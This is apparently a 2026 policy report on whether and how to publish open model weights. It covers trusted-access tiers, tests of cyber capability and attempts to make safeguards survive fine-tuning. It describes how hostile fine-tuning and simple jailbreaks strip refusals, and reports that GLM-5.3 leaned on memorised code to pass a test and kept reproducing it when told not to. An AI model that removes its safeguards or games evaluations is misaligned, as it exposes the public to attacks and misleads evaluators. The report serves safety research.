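| Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on models up to GPT-6 Sol, but generally not on newer ones |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber |
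| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations, with separate approval | OpenAI's newest specialised cyber model |

Applicants have to prove their identity. According to Willison (2026), individuals do this with a photograph of a government ID, which the company Persona processes. Organisations also describe their work and sign legal declarations. Approved users may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and they can't resell their access or build it into a product. Since September, individuals have had to log in with a physical security key, which makes it harder for a criminal to take over a vetted account.

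OpenAI monitors how people use the models and may limit access for customers whose contracts prevent it from keeping records of their requests. The contract lets OpenAI suspend or end a customer's access at its sole discretion and without a refund. OpenAI doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

Anthropic has widened access to its Mythos models similarly, starting with a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing. On 2 June it added 150 more in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company had made wider access conditional on building such safeguards. In one test, Mythos had taken only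 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows.

The June export order interrupted this expansion. Washington later relented and allowed more than 100 American companies and institutions to use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Vetted security teams and life scientists can now apply to use the newest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

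None of these steps includes publishing weights. Publishing them would require stronger evidence than any earlier step, because Anthropic can end each extension of hosted access if it goes badly but cannot recall published weights.

### Tiers for weights

Özcan and colleagues apply the same idea to the weights. They want developers to widen access in proportion to demonstrated safety, and they describe several forms of access without numbering them or drawing exact boundaries between them.

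| Model | Access | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Most models, below the danger thresholds | Public weights | A risk assessment to current standards before release |
| Frontier models above a threshold, but with clear scientific benefits | Downloads for verified researchers | Credentials, and security against leaks and misuse |
| Models suitable for wider research, but not for download | A sandbox, where people can experiment without receiving the weights | Use inside a controlled environment |
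| Models that are unsafe in any open tier | No open release | None that the developer can yet meet |

Their precedents for verified downloads are medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give sensitive data to researchers who meet certain standards. But one leaked copy defeats any gated download, and a leak becomes likely as more people receive the files. If 1,000 researchers each have a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking or losing the files in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 63%. The sandbox is much safer for a really dangerous model, although researchers could change the weights only as far as the developer's tools allowed.

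Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Intelligence agencies could contribute secret information, which the institutes would turn into guidance without revealing it. Common thresholds are meant to stop each developer from deciding alone. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published, with few constraints, an update of R1 that scored higher on general tests. Those scores don't show that R1 was equally dangerous, but nobody was responsible for checking whether it was.

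Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, add that some weights might one day be available only to verified users for approved purposes. They also criticise how OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss. It acted without outside oversight, after concluding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available, a standard they call a "moving target".

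### The missing pass mark

None of these proposals sets a score or measured level of risk at which a developer may publish a model's weights. Amodei names the kinds of risk to test for, and Lehane asks for common tests. Özcan and colleagues call for concrete, testable criteria but leave the institutes to write them. The green zone that Concordia AI and Z.ai propose depends on a judgement about whether a model's likely modified versions are acceptable.

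The closest thing to a pass mark is the standard OpenAI applied to gpt-oss in 2025, when it checked that even maliciously fine-tuned copies stayed below its "High" capability threshold. That standard would be much harder to meet now. By April 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.4 as High for cybersecurity. If open models are only a few months behind in cyber skills, as Brockman wrote, the best of them probably reached that level by December and would fail the same test. OpenAI hasn't said whether it would hold its next open model to this standard.

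A usable pass mark would specify who the attacker is, how much testers may spend on removing safeguards, which tasks they try, and how much improvement over existing tools is acceptable. It would also need a rule for unclear results. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that, after testing its forthcoming model Astra, it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the level above High. That result doesn't settle whether to publish. Tests can reduce the number of doubtful cases, but people who reject both a presumption of release and a presumption of restriction still need a default for the cases that remain.

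### A ban under another name

Xe Iaso (2026), a software developer, argues in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* that mandatory testing is "functionally a ban" on open weights. Iaso runs a small Qwen model privately for dull jobs such as summarising chat messages. Amodei gives few details of the tests. Iaso reads him as wanting bureaucrats to review models before release, and predicts that only large companies would then benefit from further progress.

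Amodei's exemption partly answers this objection. A small model for summarising messages is well below the frontier and would presumably not need testing, though he doesn't define "sufficiently capable". The objection is much stronger for the best open models, where a lot depends on what the test measures. If the test requires that a developer can monitor users and cut them off, every open model fails, however harmless it is. If it requires that safeguards survive modification, a developer can pass only with a technique that makes them survive. But if it measures what the model can do for an attacker once someone has removed the safeguards, a model without dangerous abilities passes, whether it is open or closed.

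The third kind of test is the fairest to open models, but it would still keep some models closed, perhaps including all the most capable ones. Özcan and colleagues accept this, and would have developers withhold any model that has no safe form of release. Such a rule is a ban on open release for models past the threshold, and its supporters should defend it as one. Amodei's denial is accurate in a narrower sense, since he opposes a ban on open models "as a category".

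Legislators could reduce the risk of a hidden ban by publishing the pass mark before the tests begin, with examples of existing open models that meet it. If they found none, they would know before voting that the rule could amount to a ban.

### Whom vetting favours, and who profits

Trusted access has favoured American organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the companies Cisco and Dragos kept access to an early version of Mythos during the June shutdown, but ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. On 30 November, Anthropic announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) access for American public-sector teams through Amazon's government cloud.

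OpenAI replies that it wants clear, objective criteria and doesn't think it appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". An individual with an identity document can apply for Daybreak Blue, which is an advantage over an invitation-only programme. But individuals can't normally apply for Red, and Blue brings few benefits on the newest models. OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, a criterion that is hardly objective and probably favours large firms.

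Developers can help smaller defenders indirectly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* promises $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a programme that lets approved security companies use OpenAI's models in services for their customers. A town council could benefit without being vetted itself, though it would have to find a supplier and pay for the service. These measures make access less unequal within the countries the developers serve, but they don't protect a foreign customer from an order like the one in June.

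Closed developers also stand to profit. Sacks and other critics share Brookings' worry that these companies could capture their regulators. In *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Stanciuc (2026) says of Lehane's requests that a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Large developers can afford auditors and monitoring more easily than small ones. A crackdown on distillation would protect large developers' models from cheaper imitations, and Axios reports that advocates of open models fear it could also restrict independently built models.

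Amodei opposes banning Chinese models, even though he acknowledges that a ban would shield American companies from competition. That counts in his favour, but his other proposals could still help Anthropic. The exemption for less capable models protects most small developers, but a developer would lose it on getting close to the frontier, just as it became a serious competitor.

It would be safer for someone other than the developers to choose the tests and run them on both open and closed models. Testing has not worked that way so far. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time. President Trump's order in June suggested that developers give the federal government 30 days to review new models, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely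 deal*. Mandatory testing should remove the advantage a developer has when it can choose who tests its models or decline outside testing.

### Abilities that appear after release

Even an independent examiner can underestimate a model. Brockman admits that OpenAI underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of its models before they broke into Hugging Face, although it knew them well and had every reason to test them carefully. Existing models can also become more capable. OpenAI wrote in April that people were getting stronger performance from them by adding more sophisticated software and letting them compute for longer. In one of OpenAI's tests of attack skills, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber when each had 300 turns, but the gap narrowed at 600, so a tester who stopped at 300 would have misjudged what the specialised model could do.

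A passed test therefore applies only to the methods available at the time, and retesting is most useful while the developer still hosts the model.

Staged release helps with this, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that 5% of models at a certain level would cause a catastrophe if published, and that testing catches 80% of these and never fails a harmless one. About 1.04% of the models that pass are still dangerous. If a catastrophe does 100 times as much harm as a safe release does good, the expected harm of publishing a model that passes is slightly greater than the expected benefit. Now suppose that developers first host each model that passes for some months while outsiders keep testing it, and that this finds half of the remaining dangerous models. The dangerous share of the rest falls to about 0.52%, and publishing them becomes worthwhile even if the delay reduces the benefit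 by a fifth.

Those months are useful only if people look for the right things. Ordinary customers of a hosted model won't discover what it could do after malicious fine-tuning, so testers need permission to fine-tune it and enough money to do so thoroughly. The wait must also be long enough for them to finish. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which may not have been enough. Since some abilities will still appear later, the pass mark for open weights would need a safety margin, like the one in the IAEA's 20% line for uranium.

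## Whether safeguards can survive the publication of weights

Anyone who sets a pass mark for open weights has to decide which of a model's safeguards to count. A safeguard that runs on the developer's servers doesn't protect a downloaded copy, and one that an attacker can remove for $100 offers little protection. Researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards into the weights, with some success in biology and much less in hacking.

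### What a download leaves behind

Filters, monitoring and account bans are separate from the model, so people who download the weights do not get these safeguards automatically. A developer can publish its filters with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs the model can trivially switch them off. The paper contrasts gpt-oss, whose weights are public, with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI could withdraw when outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

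Users who download a model's weights also get its trained tendency to refuse, but developers usually teach refusals after the model has acquired most of its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. A model that refuses to discuss a virus may therefore still contain detailed information about it, and getting the model to answer takes far less training than teaching it virology.

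Researchers have looked for training that is harder to undo. They usually measure its resistance in steps, each a small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. Developers of these methods often report that they withstand hostile training on thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attacked the same methods, the best lasted several hundred steps and many failed within dozens. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. People have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

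Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records may end up with one that refuses fewer harmful requests.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed that its refusals would not last and tested what the model could do without them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered a technically skilled attacker who could collect specialised data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attack by using OpenAI's training tools on a nearly finished version of the larger gpt-oss model.

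The researchers' training reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero without harming its general ability. They also used a web browser and extra biological data to make one version as good as they could at biology, and made another as good as they could at hacking.

The biology version improved a lot. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the ordinary model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above the 20% that the researchers estimated for human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Most of the improvement came from ending the refusals and adding the browser, so the model already had much of the knowledge.

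Wallace and colleagues compared this version with o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" danger threshold. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four more tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It was generally the best of the open models, though usually by a small margin.

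The version of gpt-oss trained for hacking was hardly better at it than the ordinary model. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model failed completely unless it got hints. The ordinary gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so training could not raise its score by removing refusals. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones.

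According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI then published the model, even though it had shown that it could remove the model's refusals. That was defensible because the model was not very dangerous without them, but, as Wallace and colleagues also say, the same reasoning will not work for a more capable model. They expect that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues, and that developers will then probably need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

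The comparison with other open models is biased against gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same hostile training, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become and may have overestimated how much danger gpt-oss added. But they may also have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss itself could become, because their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

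Even with these limits, OpenAI's test was unusually serious. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded families of open models released in 2025. The reports for six families mentioned some selection of training data for safety, none mentioned training to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported testing how dangerous its model became after hostile fine-tuning. Other developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

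### Leaving the knowledge out

If refusals fail because the model still has the knowledge it refuses to share, a developer could try to keep it from learning that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, who worked mainly at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this by training several models from scratch, all with the same design and 6.9 billion weights. One learned from ordinary data and others from data without most of the text on dangerous biology.

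The filter first searched documents for listed terms such as "pathogen". It kept those with fewer than two of the terms, which were more than 90% of the total. The strictest version discarded the rest. Another version, for part of the data, used a small language model to review the rest and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used in training, so the extra computing is not a major obstacle.

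O'Brien and colleagues then asked the models questions on biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. The standard multiple-choice test was a poor measure, since someone who always picked the longest answer would get 46% right. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model did not see the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores in unrelated subjects.

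They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a training method applied afterwards that is meant to disrupt a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject.

| What the researchers did to the model | Circuit breaking | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained it further on harmless text | Soon stopped working | Held |
| Trained it further on text about dangerous biology | Stopped working early | Held for 10,000 steps |
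| Gave it a passage that contained the answer | Held | Failed |
| Combined further training with such a passage | Failed | Failed |

The 10,000 steps covered about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Filtering withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as the earlier methods. An attacker can fairly quickly get a model to output what it has learned about virology, but has to teach the subject to a model that never learned it.

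Each attack still took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. An attacker with $1 million, the low end of what OpenAI assumed, could buy about 10,000 times as much computing. A frontier model would need more computing per step, but hardly enough to make up that difference. Casper and colleagues accept that attacks on this scale may cost only tens of dollars, and say it is unclear whether finding suitable training data would delay an attacker. The experiment shows that filtering is much better than other safeguards in the weights, but leaves open whether it would stop a well-funded group.

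The models were also far smaller and less capable than frontier models, and O'Brien and colleagues tested their factual knowledge, which is only part of helping someone in a laboratory. A larger model may be able to learn a subject from the few documents that a filter misses, though Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company had cut several biological datasets roughly in half, yet Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. But halving a dataset is much weaker than removing it, since a model trained on half of a large collection of biology papers has still been trained on a great many. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of filtering probably matter a lot, and that developers disclose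 too few of them to compare methods properly.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about dangerous biology, so that an attacker would get wrong answers. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### A part that can be removed

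A company that filters virology out of its training data can't sell the resulting model to virologists. Modular training, which Anthropic has studied with AE Studio, is meant to avoid this. The model learns the dangerous subject, but the developer confines that knowledge to one part of the network and removes that part before publishing the rest.

In ordinary training, any example can change any of the weights, so knowledge of viruses ends up spread throughout the model. A developer can instead reserve some weights for dangerous knowledge. In a simple version, text labelled as dangerous virology changes only the reserved weights, and all other text changes the remaining ones. After one training run, the developer can host the complete model for vetted scientists and publish a copy without the reserved weights.

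O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for filtered models that a company hosts. The model would contain no information about the dangerous subject, but trusted users could connect it to a database that did. This relies on the same weakness that lets an attacker supply the missing information to a downloaded copy.

Modular training works only if it cleanly separates the dangerous knowledge from the part of the model that is published. If the published part has absorbed some virology, a little further training may bring back the rest, just as it can undo refusals. A fair test would compare the published part with a model that had never seen the dangerous text. If an attacker needed as much training to teach virology to the published part as to the other model, removing the dangerous part would protect as well as filtering the training data. It would not protect better, because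 an attacker could still teach the published part virology or give it a textbook. Someone also has to label the dangerous text, which is harder in fields such as computer code, where harmless and harmful material look alike.

### Moonshot removes the hacking data

Kimi K3.1 Pro, with nearly three trillion weights, is by far the largest model on which anyone has published a with-and-without comparison of this kind. Its ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising as Moonshot trained it further. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the increase to security material in the general data it used midway through training and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the general programming tasks.

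Moonshot then tested how well the model could attack recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections switched on. The model had the source code, a short hint and three attempts at each task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
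| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |

The new training added 47.7 percentage points to K3's score without the security data and would have added 57.2 with it. About five-sixths of the 57.2-point gain therefore did not depend on the security data, and most likely came from the model becoming a better programmer. To attack a program, a model has to read unfamiliar code, notice a mistake, work out its consequences, and keep revising its own code until it runs. Programmers do all of this when they fix ordinary bugs. K3.1 Pro, trained without the security data, still scored 65.7% on a general coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

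The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can make up much of the difference by trying more often. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the released model would match the other version's 90.5% with five attempts instead of three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so it would probably need more than five, and it may be unable to do a few of them at all. Extra attempts are easy on an attacker's own copy of the software but riskier against a live system, whose owner may notice.

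Moonshot's experiment, however, is only a partial test of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the beginning, whereas Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the existing K3 and removed material only from the later stages, so the model kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Filtering everything from the start might achieve a larger reduction, but it would require removing a great deal of writing about secure programming, which would make the model less useful to people defending their own software.

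Moonshot wants to avoid making freely available AI more capable at hacking than closed models. According to Maier, it justified releasing K3.1 Pro by saying that the model was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is an argument about marginal risk, and its baseline rises whenever a closed model improves.

Independent tests confirm how far Kimi's cyberattack ability has risen. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported on a British and American study in July that gave K3 an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. On 8 December, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, on three simulated networks. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight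 model to reach that level. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for this comparison but ran Kimi as Moonshot offers it. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so an attacker using it for them would have had no refusals to remove, whereas Anthropic's refusals and filters still protect the hosted Mythos 5. A successful attack with Kimi cost about $42. Because the institute tested Kimi without further training, its result is a lower bound on Kimi's capability. An attacker who trained the security data back in might recover some or all of the missing 9.5 points, and possibly more.

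### Problems that remain

Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems, several of which affect whether a developer could ever rely on a safeguard in published weights. One is that a filter can remove every document that describes a dangerous procedure and still leave harmless documents from which a capable model could reconstruct it. Nobody can yet predict from a set of training data which abilities a model will develop.

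Another problem is that a model that lacks biological knowledge may still be able to explain a scientific paper that it looks up or that a user gives it. O'Brien and colleagues think that such a model adds little danger if the user could have found the paper anyway. This seems too optimistic, because novices in the March 2026 biosecurity trial did far better with AI than with a search engine, so models must do more than find documents. Human experts search better than beginners, so a model that lacks biological knowledge might search badly, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

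Resistance to tampering is also difficult to test. Most studies of tampering use fine-tuning, but people can alter a model in many other ways, such as by merging it with another model or deleting some of its weights. A safeguard that survives one kind of attack may fail against another, and nobody knows which small set of attacks would make a sufficient test. A developer who reports that a model resisted tampering might have chosen to test only attacks it resists.

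Some researchers would rather keep part of the model from users. A developer could publish most of the weights and run the rest on its own servers, but attackers might reconstruct the missing part, and constant communication with the servers would slow the model down. The developer could also publish the weights in encrypted form and process users' requests without decrypting them. Current methods can do this for models with tens of millions of weights, but K3.1 Pro is roughly 100,000 times as large. Neither option is really an open release, because users can't run the whole model independently, but Casper and colleagues see both as possible steps toward one.

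Private developers also have little incentive to work on safeguards in the weights. These safeguards are expensive to research and will never be perfect, and a competitor who skips them can release sooner.

### Where removing knowledge could work

The evidence for filtering is most encouraging for dangers that depend on a large body of specialised knowledge with few everyday uses, and the best example is the biology of pandemic viruses. Most people who use a model to write programs or translate contracts would never notice that this knowledge was missing. Chemical weapons may be similar, though O'Brien and colleagues did not test them. Casper and colleagues find that filtering has worked best on whole fields of science or engineering, and less well on narrower topics. An effective filter therefore has to remove much harmless research too, and some scientists will need a hosted model.

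Removal looks much less promising where the harmful skill is an ordinary skill used against somebody. Hacking is the clearest case so far, and fraud and propaganda are probably similar. A model that can write a genuine payment reminder from a bank can also write a fake one, and no filter could remove the second ability without removing the first. Filtering also does little about a model's general tendencies, such as whether it is abusive or willing to help with harmful requests, because an attacker can change these with a few examples. For these dangers, a developer deciding whether to publish should judge the model by what it can do without safeguards.

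In biology, a developer could reasonably count filtering as a partial safeguard, but how much it protects depends on who might try to undo it. Most attackers couldn't retrain a large model, but they could download a copy in which someone else had restored the knowledge. So filtering has to withstand the best-equipped group that would be willing to publish a restored copy. Before the developer releases the weights, testers could check this by giving independent biologists and engineers a budget like the one OpenAI assumed and asking them to restore the missing knowledge.

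## How much time restriction buys: from Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

A developer that can't remove hacking skill from a model's weights can still keep the weights private and let defenders use the model first. This head start lasts until somebody publishes a model that is about as good. One began in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it was unusually good at writing attack code. It was over by the end of August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with much of the same skill.

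### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

An attacker who finds a flaw in a program still needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner never intended. Few people can write good exploits. Early in 2026, AI models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 write exploits for flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, the model succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

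Mythos Preview could do both jobs without help. Anthropic announced it on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). It gave trusted defenders access through Project Glasswing so that they would have a head start before attackers had similar models. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That figure does not show how many were repaired.

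The restricted model doesn't deserve credit for all of them, either. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers could already find many of these bugs by other means, and that the security firm Aisle claimed to outperform Mythos in several tests. This objection is weaker for exploits, where the research group Epoch AI also concluded that Mythos Preview was a big jump.

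### What ExploitBench measures

Most of the later comparisons between Mythos Preview and its open rivals rely on ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. The test, described in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), uses 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it. The model then has 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can.

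The test awards credit for 16 capabilities in five tiers. At the bottom, the model only reaches the faulty code or crashes V8. Higher up, it reads and writes memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain such attacks, and then breaks out of it. At the top, it achieves arbitrary code execution, meaning it can run any code, which in a browser is like taking over a whole tab. A program scores the test and, for the higher tiers, rearranges V8's memory between runs so that a model can't pass by reusing an address that happened to work once.

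The test gives partial credit, so a model can score 30% without producing a usable attack. The model also starts with the patch, so the test measures how well it exploits a publicly known flaw that some users haven't yet fixed, not how well it finds unknown flaws.

Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on two, according to The Decoder, and no other model did so on any. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic predicted that models this capable would become widely available in six to twelve months, but the first became available in a little over three.

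### Two weeks in August

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at exploiting flaws. Meanwhile, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments.

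Those partners included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi Xin. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that the trials found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including some in Android, Windows and macOS. Axios describes more than 1,000 of the flaws as critical or high severity, while ChinaTechNews describes them as medium to high.

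Z.ai presented the release as a challenge to Mythos's restricted access. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. It also conceded that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. Z.ai published the weights at the end of August, a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Hugging Face's page for the model later showed about 410,000 downloads in one month, a figure that probably counts many users more than once.

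By Z.ai's own measurements, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, released in June, to 54.4% for GLM-5.3 two months later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Z.ai rewarded the model for finding security flaws but didn't intend its skill at exploiting them to rise so much. Both versions use the same base model, and all the gains came from further training, so a regulator watching for large new training runs could easily have missed them.

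### How close GLM-5.3 came

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gave the first official assessment on 17 September. It rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues note in their own assessment of 29 September. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, in Anthropic's tests, the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), compared with 56 (13.7%) for Mythos Preview. Chance could easily produce this difference.

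GLM-5.3 appears somewhat further behind on ExploitGym, a larger test in which a model has to break into a running program and retrieve a hidden code. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks within two hours, or 17.5%. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports 105 of 869 for GLM-5.3, or 12.1%. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Z.ai adjusted its time limit for how fast each model runs, but they suggest that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview at only some kinds of exploit.

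It hadn't caught up with the newest closed models. The DeepLearning.AI article reports that Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, scored 78.0% on ExploitBench. By 10 November Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5.2, which it said was even better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

Fasano and colleagues also tested the model's safeguards. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was judging a competitor that had set out to challenge its release policy, but the security firm Irregular, which tested the published weights in October, met no refusals. Z.ai had told Reuters that the model had several layers of protection, including systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Screening and monitoring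 protect only the copies run by Z.ai or another host that uses them, so the two weeks of strengthening did very little for the version people downloaded.

Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In one method, GLM-5.3 used a foothold in an application to reach internal services and then coordinated work across several machines. Irregular had seen closed models begin to do this with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Open-weight models may therefore have lagged closed ones by as much as eight months on this kind of attack.

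Irregular also found that the model's memory of public code makes some scores less trustworthy. It had planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model was helped by remembering the original code, which it could compare with the altered version. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when told not to. Closed models use their memory in the same way, so this doesn't necessarily give GLM-5.3 an advantage in a comparison, but a model that remembers public code such as Linux may do worse on a company's private software.

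Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This agrees with Z.ai's own figures, so at least the size of the increase is not in much doubt.

### Lambert's reply

On 6 October Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open OLMo models, responded to Anthropic's warning. He wrote that more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

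By 6 October, investigators had not publicly traced any serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is strong evidence against the most alarming predictions and against a flood of attacks, but hardly any evidence against a few, because 39 days is a short time and many attacks would not be traced. Investigators who examine a break-in find the attacker's code and the damage, which seldom show which model wrote the code, and no developer monitors the downloaded copies. If GLM-5.3 enabled one serious attack a month and investigators publicly traced one in five to it, there would be a 77% chance of hearing of none by 6 October. With ten such attacks a month, the chance would fall to about 8%.

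Lambert's point has also become less reassuring since October. CyberScoop reported in November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, some of which ran on cheap open models. A general rise doesn't show which model any particular attacker used, so it neither confirms nor refutes what Lambert wrote about GLM-5.3.

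He had made a different argument in the spring, in an essay that the site 4o4-ai summarises. He wrote that downloading a model's weights is not enough to reproduce what it can do in practice, because the user also needs computing power and good tools. The hardware needed to run GLM-5.3's 753 billion weights will stop many amateurs, but a ransomware gang can rent it, and other people will write and share the tools.

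### How far behind open models are

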